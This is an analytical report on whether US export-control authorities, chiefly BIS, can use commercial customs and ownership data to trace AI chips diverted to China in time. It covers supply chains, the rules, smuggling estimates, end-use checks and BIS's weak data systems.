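# Commercial Data and Export-Control Enforcement: Can Agencies Trace Diverted AI Chips in Time?

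## How AI chips are sold, controlled and diverted

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful ones, chiefly to keep them out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of civilian goods with military uses, writes and enforces these restrictions. Large numbers of restricted chips have reached China anyway, mostly, it seems, through companies in other countries. Moving a controlled item to an unauthorized destination, user or use is called diversion.

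One common view is that BIS learns too late where chips have gone because private parties hold the records that would show it. These include customs-data vendors, providers of company-ownership databases, distributors and chip sellers. Whether access to these records would help depends on how the chips move, what the law requires of sellers, and how long investigators have before the information stops being useful.

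### From designer to data center

Nvidia, a Californian company with an estimated 80 to 95 percent of the AI chip market, designs the H100, for some years the standard chip for training large models. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures it as a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Nvidia then typically sells the chip to a server builder such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, which puts about eight into one machine.

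Some customers buy directly from Nvidia and some from the server builder, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). Others buy from a reseller, who got the server from a distributor. There are only a few big distributors, mainly TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, but there are many resellers around the world, most of them small. The server is finally installed in a rack in a data center.

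Title, or legal ownership, passes with each sale, from Nvidia to a server builder, then to a distributor, a reseller and the customer. Custody, or physical possession, follows a different path, because freight companies and warehouses hold servers they never own. The customer may also rent space in someone else's data center, leaving servers it owns in the custody of the building's operator. A sale produces a purchase order and an invoice, while a shipment produces an air waybill or a bill of lading (the carrier's document naming the cargo and the parties) and later a warehouse receipt. No one in the chain needs all of these records to do business, and in a long chain probably no one has them all.

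How much Nvidia knows about a buyer depends on the size of the deal. Large orders often involve a three-way negotiation between the buyer, the server builder and Nvidia, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In those cases Nvidia at least knows who claims to be buying. When a server goes through a distributor and two resellers, Nvidia may know very little after the first sale.

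### What the rules cover

BIS defines the controlled chips by performance rather than by name. The main measure is total processing performance, which is roughly the number of operations a chip carries out per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The controls also cover servers that contain such chips. After the first rules of October 2022, Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, with slower links between chips but nearly the same computing power. BIS restricted those in October 2023. Nvidia then made the much weaker H20, and BIS required a license for that too in April 2025, though it relented in July. Each new restriction gave Chinese buyers another reason to look for other sources.

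Whether a sale needs a license depends on where the chip is going and who is buying it. Shipments to China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo need one. So do sales anywhere in the world to a company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in one of those places. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), restated the headquarters requirement and in November added Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to the destinations that need a license. Before that, a seller could in practice ship to a Malaysian firm with no Chinese parent without a license, because BIS never enforced the worldwide licensing rule of January 2025. Most known diversion dates from those years.

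Chips that require an export license can sometimes still be sold legally to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the agency has since January reviewed applications to send Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips from the United States to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal. It still presumes refusal for stronger chips and for H200s that would reach China from a third country. The same model of chip can therefore be legal or illegal depending on its route, so someone who finds an H200 in a Shanghai data center needs to know how it got there to establish a violation.

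US export controls apply to goods abroad, a principle the government describes as "the law follows the goods," as quoted by Avellar and Grunewald. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers between parties inside a single foreign country. The foreign direct product rule extends this to advanced chips that foreign factories make with US technology, and BIS has kept the rule's worldwide scope, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 made in Taiwan and resold in Kuala Lumpur is still subject to US rules, even if it has never been in the United States.

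U.S. enforcement abroad is more limited in practice. BIS can impose a civil penalty on a foreign firm by itself, but an arrest requires a Justice Department indictment and usually an extradition, and reading a foreign reseller's books may require the cooperation of the reseller's government. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that American officers have a much harder time noticing a diversion or intervening because factories outside the United States make most of these chips.

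### Who answers for a resale

Suppose a server builder lawfully sells servers to a reseller in Singapore, which then sends them to Shenzhen without a license. The reseller has broken US law, but the builder has done so only if it had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to do this. The export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability as well as certainty, and officials may infer it from a seller's willful avoidance of the facts. BIS's guidance to exporters adds a duty to inquire whenever a deal shows a red flag, which is a sign of possible diversion, such as a buyer whose business has no evident use for the goods. The guidance also tells sellers not to "self-blind" by avoiding information that might raise a red flag.

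That is fairly demanding on paper, but Grunewald and Fist think the system rewards ignorance. A criminal penalty requires a willful violation. BIS can impose civil penalties without showing positive knowledge, but it is reportedly reluctant to. In December 2024 the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee urged BIS to treat a failure to investigate red flags as a knowing violation when diversion follows, which suggests that BIS had not been doing so. The ban on self-blinding is of limited help because the duty to inquire starts with a red flag, and a seller that collects little information about its customers' customers will see few of them.

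Commercial data therefore has a legal use as well as an investigative one. If BIS or a data vendor shows a seller a suspicious shipment record, the seller can no longer easily claim ignorance.

### How chips get diverted

Diversion usually begins with a sale of servers that looks lawful. The buyer is an intermediary company in a transit country, which is a country that goods pass through on the way to their real destination. The company falsely names itself or a local customer as the user in an end-user statement, the document in which a buyer declares who will use the goods and for what. The servers arrive in the transit country and are later sent on to China.

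Grunewald and Fist place most of the intermediaries in East and Southeast Asia and think two kinds handle most large-scale diversion. Shell companies, which have no real business, buy relatively small lots from resellers. Cloud providers that run real businesses but also serve as fronts buy in bulk from server builders or Nvidia and pass on some of the chips. The cloud providers are probably harder to catch from documents because much of their paperwork is accurate, since the company and the data center exist and some of the chips are there.

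Sellers in China have little need to hide, because selling export-controlled chips is legal there, and the gray market is active. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online platforms and found 132 listings for restricted chips or servers, though some were no doubt fake.

### How many chips

In October 2023, CNAS (2023) guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, perhaps the low thousands, would enter China that year. Later estimates are roughly a hundred times larger. They measure computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the capacity of one H100 in 8-bit operations per second. A B200, from Nvidia's next generation, counts as about 2.5 H100e.

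The most thorough estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's stock of AI computing power. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of all AI computing power in China. The estimate excludes chips in other countries that Chinese firms rent over the internet.

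Epoch AI reaches its figure by estimating the same quantity in two ways. One of these, the diversion estimate, starts from alleged cases in indictments and press investigations, which range from a student with six chips to the Super Micro case with about 80,000. The cases total about 282,000 H100e. Two of them, Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths of that, and courts have yet to test most of the allegations. Epoch AI lowers the total to allow for claims that may be false or overstated and for chips that may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of about 530,000 H100e.

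Estimating total smuggling from known cases requires a detection rate, and the evidence for one is thin. Epoch AI assumes that journalists and officials have noticed about a quarter of the smuggling. Its main text gives a 90 percent range of 10 to 80 percent, but a footnote gives 10 to 60 percent. The discrepancy matters mostly at the low end of the smuggling estimate, where total smuggling is 1.25 times the known amount if 80 percent has been detected and 1.67 times if 60 percent has. At 10 percent detection, the total is ten times the known amount in either version. None of these rates comes from observing chip smuggling. Epoch AI used tax evasion and corporate fraud as reference points, putting their detection rates at 25 and 33 percent. It justifies choosing a higher rate than for some other illicit trades by noting that one arrest can expose years of earlier shipments. That seems right,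 but it means that "detected" includes chips that investigators learned about long after they could have stopped them. The share of shipments noticed while they can still be stopped is surely smaller.

For the resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors in China's gray market by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and it allows for much larger dealers during the months when the H20 was banned. It then adds an allowance for chips that end users bring in without a middleman. This gives a median of 700,000, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The published figure averages the resale and diversion simulations, with more weight on diversion. Averaging also narrows the interval, as Epoch AI acknowledges, so the published range is tighter partly because of the method.

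Two earlier estimates are lower. Grunewald and Fist's CNAS estimate covers only 2024 and is about 140,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds a simulation for 2025 to the CNAS estimate.

| H100e smuggled, median (90% interval) | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
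|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist, as converted by Epoch AI | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, taken from CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

ChinaTalk gives the CNAS figure for 2024 as 140,000 because it counts every smuggled chip as a full H100, while Epoch AI gives 103,000 because it reads the CNAS model as including about a third older, weaker A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes more of the newest chips than ChinaTalk does, which explains a good part of the remaining gap.

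The three estimates are not independent, so their rough agreement does not amount to three separate confirmations. ChinaTalk starts from the CNAS number, and Epoch AI uses the CNAS assumptions about vendors in the resale part of its estimate. All three rely on much the same handful of newspaper investigations. They are also sensitive to individual news reports. News of the Super Micro case alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 chips. The estimates do support the conclusion that the trade runs to hundreds of thousands of chips and grew from 2024 to 2025, but they cannot show whether enforcement is catching most of it or a tenth.

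### What "in time" means

A trace can arrive in time for one purpose and hopelessly late for another. Three deadlines matter, and they are far apart.

The tightest deadline is when the goods leave the transit country. Officials may still be able to stop the chips before then, but afterwards they mostly cannot, because Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments reportedly limit what BIS may investigate inside China. The window appears to last weeks. In 2024, buyers in China waited weeks rather than months for smuggled chips, according to press reports that Grunewald and Fist collected. In one case reconstructed by the news site The Information, 2,400 H100s worth $120 million spent an unspecified number of weeks in Malaysia before moving on.

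A looser deadline is to complete the trace before the network's next shipment. The first cargo is gone, but the people, money and suppliers behind it are still in place, and officials can hinder them with arrests, penalties or a place on the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign parties to whom exports need a license that it usually refuses. Feldgoise describes the aim of enforcement similarly in his conversation with Tavenner, saying that officials can't stop all diversion but can reduce it in future by finding and breaking up large smuggling rings. The time available depends on how often the ring ships. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025 alone. It also depends on what the trace finds. A shell company takes hours or days to set up and can take years to expose, so if the trace identifies only a shell, the network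 may be able to replace it in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars.

The last deadline is the point at which the chips have lost most of their value. Finding them before then can still show who is training models on them, and may help Nvidia withhold repairs and support. This deadline is the hardest to put a date on. Newer chips soon outperform older ones, and the B200 began shipping less than two years after the H100. But smugglers were still moving the A100 in 2024, four years after its release. Prices have held up too. CNAS (2026) finds that demand for chips has more than offset the price falls that efficiency gains would otherwise have caused. A smuggled chip probably stays useful for several years, which is long enough for even a slow investigation to find it while it is still in use.

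There are two delays to measure against each deadline. Record delay is the time between an event, such as a shipment, and when an investigator can read a record of it. Time to action is the time between a diversion and the first official step that hinders the network behind it. A customs record that takes three months to appear comes too late to stop a cargo in Malaysia, but it may be quick enough to stop the next one if somebody reads it and acts.

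## What the US export-control agency can already see

In May 2026 Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, wrote to Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, urging the agency to buy more commercial data and better software to analyze it. Banks (2026), in *Senator Banks Urges BIS to Modernize Technology to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement*, complains that BIS "lacks timely access to some of the most valuable commercial data" for its work. The argument has four steps:

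1. Diversion leaves traces in commercial records.
2. BIS lacks these records or gets them late.
3. With them, BIS would detect diversion sooner.
4. Sooner detection would reduce diversion.

Banks supports the first three steps mostly with a single case. Huawei was getting TSMC chips through a company called Sophgo, and BIS learned of it only after a private teardown firm had found out. The case is decent evidence that BIS can miss something large, but it doesn't show how often purchased data would have led BIS to a violation first. Banks seems to assume the last step and never argues for it. That step may well be true, but a network that can replace a shell company in an afternoon might get caught early, and repeatedly, without shipping many fewer chips.

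It is unclear whether BIS has answered Banks, who asked for a staff briefing on six questions, including which commercial tools BIS uses now and whether it plans to hire teardown firms. Such briefings are normally private, and none of the press releases in BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) between the letter and mid-November responds to it. BIS also has a reason to keep its answers private. Officials asked the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, not to publish details of the open and purchased data that BIS uses, because Russia and China have changed their behavior after earlier disclosures. CSIS agreed and left the details out of *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security* (November 2022). Outsiders therefore can't list exactly which commercial records BIS lacks, but it is easier to establish what BIS's own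 records leave out.

### License applications and export filings

When a sale needs a license, BIS learns the seller, the buyer and the goods from the application before the chips ship, which is earlier than any customs database could provide that information. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, taking 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025.

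Smugglers mostly don't apply for licenses. Before November 2026, a front company in Malaysia that hid its Chinese customer could in practice buy without a license, so the purchase did not appear in the license files. The license requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad dates from November 2023, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, but a seller applies only if it knows who the parent is and is willing to admit it. The license files probably had the fewest records for the places where most known diversion began.

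BIS officials told staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that enforcement staff lack the resources to examine every license application in detail, so they keep a watch list of doubtful parties and concentrate on applications that name them (*The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine*, 2024). An application naming only a newly registered shell company would get less scrutiny, because the company will not be on the list.

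Export filings cover far more transactions than license applications do. Exporters submit them electronically before goods leave the United States, whether or not the sale needs a license, and the government's main trade database holds tens of billions of records. BIS can use the filings to find every declared shipment to a buyer it suspects. But a filing is only the exporter's own statement, and it can be false. One man sentenced in October 2024 had submitted false filings to help a ring smuggle stolen vehicles. A seller who believes a false end-user statement will unknowingly repeat it in the filing.

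Commerce Department data covers only direct exports from the United States, which CSIS called a major gap in monitoring the re-export of US goods from transit countries. CSIS was referring to goods that leave the United States, but the gap is wider for AI chips that were never in the country. Suppose TSMC makes a batch of H100s in Taiwan, a Taiwanese factory builds them into servers, and the servers are flown to Kuala Lumpur and later to Shenzhen. US law governs every leg of that journey, but none of them requires a US export filing. If the servers had started in California, the exporter would have had to file for the first leg, naming the Malaysian company as the recipient, but there would still be no filing for the illegal leg to Shenzhen.

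The Super Micro case may have partly resembled the California case. BIS describes the goods as US servers routed through intermediaries in Southeast Asia, and the indictment puts their value at $2.5 billion. If some of them left from US ports, BIS had filings for them, but these would have looked like ordinary sales to Asian companies. An analyst might have noticed how much one intermediary was buying, but would have needed another record to learn that the servers had been shipped onward.

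Customs officials in Taiwan and Malaysia, the freight company, and the factory all have records of the flight to Kuala Lumpur, but BIS does not automatically receive any of them. This is the best support for the claim that BIS lacks the records it needs.

### End-use checks

The most direct way for BIS to find out where a server is is still to send someone to look. In an end-use check, an official visits the buyer or distributor to check whether the company is genuine, whether it received the goods and what it did with them. The result is "favorable" if officials detected no violation, "unfavorable" if they found one or the company gave false information, and "unverified" if they couldn't tell, perhaps because they couldn't find the company. BIS told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that about a quarter of checks come back unfavorable or unverified. That isn't an estimate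 of the diversion rate, since BIS presumably visits the buyers it has doubts about.

BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, up from 1,509 in 2023, according to the Government Accountability Office's audit *Export Controls* (2025) for the earlier figure. The 2025 total covers every kind of controlled good, and BIS does not report a separate number for AI chips. Only 54 of the checks took place before shipment, and the other 1,786 came afterwards. A check after shipment can still be in time if officers arrive while the chips are in a transit country, where they seem to spend some weeks before moving on. BIS does not report how soon after delivery its officers usually arrive.

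BIS also had only eleven officers abroad in June 2024, in nine countries. Their postings included Singapore, Taiwan, Hong Kong, China and India. Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia had no officer of their own, though nearby officers may cover them, since each is responsible for the surrounding area. Where no officer is responsible, BIS sends two agents who can complete 25 to 30 checks in a week, but it could visit any one of these countries only every two to three years. A smuggling network could open a warehouse there, move several generations of servers through it and close it between visits.

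A check has two further limits that extra officers would only partly fix. First, it records only what was in the building that day. A cloud company that sends half its chips to China can show an official a data center busy with the other half, and it can ship more after the official leaves. Second, BIS has to know about a delivery before it can check on it. If chips went from Taiwan to Malaysia with no license and no US filing, BIS would first have to learn about the delivery from someone else.

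Knowing where to look doesn't guarantee that BIS will check, either. The Senate staff obtained sales data from four American chipmakers (AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments) and found that their combined exports to Armenia were nearly 12 times higher in 2023 than in 2021. Public reports had already named Armenia as a route for smuggling chips to Russia. In fiscal 2022 and 2023, BIS carried out a total of five Russia-related checks in Armenia and none in neighboring Georgia, another suspected route. BIS officials told the Senate staff that they would do significantly more checks if they could hire more officers. With better data, BIS might have moved some of its 1,304 Russia-related checks in those years to Armenia, but it would not have done more checks in total.

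### What BIS can demand, and what others volunteer

BIS can compel companies to hand over much of the information it lacks. The Export Control Reform Act allows it to inspect books and records, issue subpoenas, carry out searches under warrant and run undercover operations. The export regulations require parties to keep records of controlled transactions for five years, whether or not anyone suspects them of a violation, so the purchase orders and end-user statements from a sale in 2024 should still exist. These records are likely to be more detailed than anything BIS could buy from a data vendor.

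A subpoena is most useful once an investigator knows whom to send it to. If BIS has the name of a suspicious reseller, it can subpoena a server builder in California for records of everything the builder sold to that reseller, and may learn the names of other buyers in the network. The reseller's own records in Malaysia are harder to obtain.

BIS could ask for records before it has a suspect, though, and it seems to have done little of this. The Senate staff got the figures for Armenia by asking four companies for data on their exports to Russia and ten other countries. BIS has at least as much power to ask. Its officials told the staff that no law requires them to rely on companies' voluntary cooperation, but that they think cooperation works better than writing detailed requirements. Between the start of fiscal 2022 and May 2024, BIS reviewed the compliance programs of only four semiconductor-related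 companies. American companies therefore hold some of the data that Banks says BIS lacks, and BIS has chosen not to collect it. This is less true of records held abroad.

Companies also report their own violations in exchange for lower penalties. In June 2026 the German manufacturer Bosch, which had disclosed its own violations, agreed to pay BIS $36 million over sensors and software worth $72 million that it had sent to Huawei. BIS says that the goods were foreign-made and that Bosch shipped them from outside the United States from September 2020 to September 2024. Legally, this is close to the Taiwan-to-Malaysia problem, since the foreign direct product rule covered goods for which there would have been no US filing. Disclosure can therefore reveal violations that US filings would miss, but Bosch is a large firm with a reputation and a lot of other US business to protect, which a shell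 company doesn't have.

Tips can come from people other than the violator. A warehouse worker or a rival dealer may know that servers are leaving for China before it shows up in any document. But a tip depends on someone noticing and deciding to report it, and BIS's annual report does not give the number of tips received or of cases that began with one. Intelligence agencies may also be able to learn what happens inside China, where BIS officers mostly cannot go. Some of these agencies told CSIS that BIS's outdated systems made it hard to share information with BIS. The amount of this intelligence that concerns AI chips is secret, so outsiders cannot tell how far it makes up for the missing shipment records.

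BIS sometimes acts while it can still stop the goods. In fiscal 2025 it detained 705 shipments and seized 232. These figures cover all controlled goods, and BIS cannot detain a server at a US port if the server never passes through one.

### Records that BIS has but struggles to use

BIS's data does not include shipments that have no US filing. Separately, a search can fail to find a company's name that is already in a license file. Buying more records will not fix this search problem and could make it worse by giving analysts more to search with the same tools.

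BIS analysts had poor tools in 2022. CSIS spoke to more than 50 people, including current and former BIS officials, and nearly all were worried about the agency's technology. Analysts worked mainly with Google searches and Microsoft Excel. Parts of the main trade database kept crashing, so an analyst who ran the same query twice might get different records. An analyst who found nothing on a company therefore couldn't be sure that the database held no records on it.

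The best-known figure from that study is that enforcement officers spent 80 percent of their time looking for data and 20 percent analyzing it. It comes from one interviewee, although the Senate staff later attributed it to "BIS personnel". CSIS also suggested that modest investment could make analysts five to ten times more productive, but this is a projection that it did not measure at BIS. If the 80 percent is right, eliminating search time would give an analyst five times as many hours for analysis, which only reaches the bottom of that range. Any further gain would have to come from software that improves the analysis itself, for instance by flagging that a supposed tractor manufacturer shares a phone number with a supplier to the Russian military. That kind of match is plausible and would be useful against shell companies.

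Senate staff viewed BIS's systems firsthand in August 2024. BIS had built the core ones in 2006 and patched them since, and the staff concluded that all the problems CSIS had described remained. In the system for license applications, officers could search for only one entity at a time. Some fields needed an exact match, so a search for a company's name with "Inc." could miss the same company listed with "Incorporated". Results were inconsistent, and exports to Excel were often incomplete. To get a full answer, several analysts would run overlapping searches, export what they could and compare their spreadsheets.

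Exact-match searches work especially poorly against the networks that divert AI chips, because their companies are often new and a Chinese name can have several spellings in the Latin alphabet. Language is also a problem. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, a former BIS official told House committee staff that the bureau had one employee proficient in Mandarin while the official worked there.

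The search function in the investigators' case-file system could not find text inside documents, so an agent checking whether a reseller's name appeared in an old case had to open the files one by one. Agents also had to upload documents one at a time, and the system did not accept Excel files, even though the agency's analysts work in Excel. Purchased customs data usually comes as very large tables, so in 2024 BIS would have had trouble attaching an extract to a case, and even more trouble comparing it with every other case.

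These accounts describe 2022 and 2024, and some of the faults may have been fixed since. There is little evidence, however, that BIS has replaced its systems. In June 2025 GAO found BIS still processing applications in the same licensing system, CUESS, and reported only incremental improvements to its databases. BIS had asked for money in its 2025 budget request to begin a broader modernization. In its annual report for fiscal 2025, BIS announces a "major ramp-up" in enforcement staff for 2026 but does not mention a new data system in its review of the year. When Banks wrote in May 2026, he still asked, among other things, what plans BIS had to improve its software.

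GAO focused mainly on whether information reaches the other departments that review license applications. BIS works in CUESS, which is unclassified, and sends applications to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy through a separate classified system. It keeps its background reports on how risky foreign buyers are on a classified website that only a few people at Defense and Energy can open. BIS does not attach these reports to the application, so an Energy official may not know one exists. Officials at the reviewing departments told GAO that they had sometimes recommended refusing a license just to trigger the formal dispute process, because BIS then has to show everyone more of the information.

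Limited sharing between agencies can hide signs of diversion. Suppose BIS has written a report doubting that a Malaysian buyer is what it claims to be, and the Defense Department knows something about the buyer's director. The agencies might not share this information until someone objects to the license. GAO also found that BIS had dropped conditions from licenses without consulting the department that had asked for them. Defense officials identified seven such licenses. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five, saying they were redundant or did not apply to the sale. The Commerce Department accepted all of GAO's recommendations, including one to give reviewers access to all relevant information on each application. GAO's findings concern licensing, so they do not establish that BIS's criminal investigators have the same problem. However, CSIS had heard similar complaints about sharing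 from intelligence officials.

BIS can also follow up only so many leads. CSIS found in 2022 that analysts, even with bad software, were already identifying more than enough suspicious companies to keep every enforcement agent busy. Assembling the evidence to put a company on the Entity List takes weeks or months, and few analysts do this work. CSIS therefore recommended 48 additional enforcement positions alongside the new technology. Without them, earlier detection would mostly have added to the backlog. Staffing may be less of a constraint now, since funded enforcement positions rose from 171 in fiscal 2013 to 247 in fiscal 2024, according to GAO, and BIS says it is hiring more. But more data would speed up enforcement only to the extent that it helps agents choose better cases or finish them faster.

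### What the November 2026 rules add

BIS's rules on remote access and on five more countries took effect on November 19, 2026. Through them, BIS should get some of the missing records without buying data.

The license requirement for Malaysia and the four other countries matters more for smuggling. It also covers shipments that start outside the United States and transfers within the five countries. A company flying servers from Taiwan to Kuala Lumpur must now apply to BIS before they leave and name the intended recipient. A front company must therefore deceive a licensing officer as well as its supplier. If BIS approves the sale, it has a list of the chips and a stated recipient it can visit.

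Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided that the seller reports the transaction. BIS should therefore get a record of those sales too, though a report does not give it the same chance to refuse them. Someone could try to evade the rule by setting up a front company in the United States to buy chips for a data center in Malaysia. Whether that works will depend on how carefully sellers check who really controls the buyer.

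The other new requirement deals with Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad instead of importing chips. BIS said in 2009 that its regulations did not cover computing power provided over the internet, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center in Malaysia could therefore rent its chips to a Chinese company without a license, so BIS had no license files showing who was using them.

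An exporter now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, added up across linked data centers. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. Data centers already above the threshold must get a license within 90 days of the rule taking effect, by mid-February 2027, or "face future export restrictions", as Morrison Foerster quotes the rule. The requirement also applies if a data center changes customers after the chips arrive. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

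The rule will produce customer files as well as license applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says that data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. BIS won't see much of this material unless it asks, so the files will be most useful to an investigator who already has a particular data center in mind. They will also be only as reliable as the ownership records the companies consult.

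BIS will also have better records of chips that reach China legally. Since January 2026, it has required H200s and similar products to be tested independently in the United States before it licenses their sale to China, and the Chinese buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers. Because the chips must come from the United States, each shipment should have an export filing. If an investigator later learns of H200s in a Chinese data center, BIS can at least check whether it licensed any for that buyer. This check will not identify an individual smuggled chip unless someone has recorded serial numbers.

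The new license requirement does not cover every possible transit country, and BIS has loosened its rules for one of them. In July 2026 it announced that the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain approved companies could receive AI chips and servers without a license, so BIS will no longer get a license application before chips reach those buyers. The UAE has committed to preventing diversion, and BIS had an export control officer there as of 2024. But the UAE was also on the Senate staff's list of places with companies that pass American chips on to Russia.

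## Customs records and trade statistics

When servers arrive in Kuala Lumpur, the importer declares them to Malaysian customs, and if they later leave for Shenzhen, the exporter should declare that too. BIS does not automatically receive either declaration. However, private companies sell customs records from a number of countries, so subscribers such as journalists can sometimes read the import declaration. These records cover some of the shipments that US export filings miss, which makes them an obvious purchase for BIS.

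Customs data includes shipment records and trade statistics. A shipment record describes one consignment and usually names the sender and receiver. Trade statistics give monthly totals for each kind of product, without names. Investigators mostly want names, but the totals can also point to smuggling when two countries' figures for the same trade disagree.

### What the vendors sell

ImportGenius, an American trade-data company, gets its US records through Freedom of Information Act requests and licenses the rest from foreign agencies and other suppliers. It advertises 3.3 billion shipment records from more than 25 countries and promises that the data is admissible in federal court (*Search global import and export records*). Sayari (2025), a competitor that combines trade records with company registers, claimed over a billion records from more than 70 jurisdictions, including China, India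 and Mexico.

Sayari takes most of its trade data from bills of lading. A typical record includes a description of the goods, the product code, supplier, buyer, countries of departure and arrival, and value. An analyst can use these fields to list what a company has received and from whom, then look up those suppliers' other customers. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million.

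Coverage is thin in some of the places that matter most for AI chips. S&P Global's *Bill of Lading (PIERS)* offers records from the US and 13 other markets, all in Latin America except India and Vietnam. It does not cover Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Taiwan. Another vendor, Big Trade Data, compiles Malaysian and Indonesian records. Journalists who follow Taiwan's exports seem to work from monthly totals, which suggests that records naming Taiwanese exporters are hard to buy. According to Bellingcat's *ImportGenius*, a guide for journalists, the fields differ from country to country and vendors update them at different intervals. BIS would therefore need several subscriptions and would still have gaps.

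### American records cover the wrong direction

US bills of lading are the fastest records on the market. According to Datamyne, another vendor, they become available 24 hours after the government processes the shipment. But the detailed ones cover US imports by sea, and an investigator looking for diverted chips wants to trace exports, which usually leave by air.

Customs regulations in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, let anyone copy and publish an arriving ship's cargo declaration. For departing ships, they forbid copying the names of consignees, the parties due to receive the goods. Importers can also hide their names on inbound records under the statute reproduced in GovInfo's *Title 19—Customs Duties*, which lets them claim confidential treatment by filing a certification every two years.

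Air cargo manifests are closed to the public. The statute leaves some room for doubt, since it provides for disclosure of information in a "vessel vessel or aircraft manifest", with the first word printed twice. ImportGenius and a rival vendor, Panjiva, sued US Customs and Border Protection for the aircraft manifests and lost. The federal appeals court in New York held in 2020 that the disclosure duty covers only ships' manifests (Justia, *Panjiva, Inc. v. United States Customs and Border Protection*, 2020). CustomsCity's *Requesting Confidential Treatment of Vessel Manifest Data* confirms that the government publishes neither air nor truck manifests.

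This closure hurts journalists and researchers more than it hurts BIS, which already has the export filing for any server that leaves a US airport. BIS would therefore learn very little about outgoing chips from the American part of a vendor's database. The foreign part might be worth paying for, particularly records of arrivals in Malaysia and its neighbors. ImportGenius's foreign data covers all modes of transport, including air, according to Bellingcat.

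### How late the records are

Foreign customs records arrive more slowly than American ones, but the delay may be short. Bloomberg's investigation of Megaspeed, published in December 2025, used Malaysian and Indonesian customs records that ran through November, so at least some of them must have been only a few weeks old.

Official statistics take somewhat longer. The Department of Statistics Malaysia published its December 2025 figures on January 20, in *Malaysia External Trade Statistics Bulletin December 2025* (2026). A December shipment would therefore have taken 20 to 50 days to appear in a total, depending on its date.

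| Record | Names the companies? | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| US sea imports | Yes, unless a company has opted out | About a day |
| US air cargo | Closed to the public | Does not apply |
| Malaysian and Indonesian shipment records | Yes | Apparently a few weeks |
| Malaysian monthly statistics | No | About 20 to 50 days |
| US monthly statistics | No | One to two months after the vendor's source releases them |

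A record that is a few weeks old might reach an investigator while the cargo is still in the transit country, but the investigator would then have to notice the record, find the warehouse and persuade local officials to act. Investigators will rarely manage all of this in time. The same record arrives soon enough to expose a buyer who places orders for a year or more, as Megaspeed did.

### How a server disappears into a product code

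Customs offices classify goods using the Harmonized System, an international list of product codes. The first four digits of a code form a heading, and further digits subdivide it. In a report on Taiwan's exports, Tom's Hardware noted that heading 8471 covers nearly all types of computers, from notebooks and tablets to AI servers. The Taiwanese figures it used were available only by heading.

Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of goods under that heading to Malaysia in March 2025. In June 2026, Malaysian customs seized 72 AI servers, which it valued at about $13 million, or $180,000 each. The March 2025 total could represent roughly 10,000 servers at that price or two million laptops at $900 each, and the figure alone does not show which goods were shipped.

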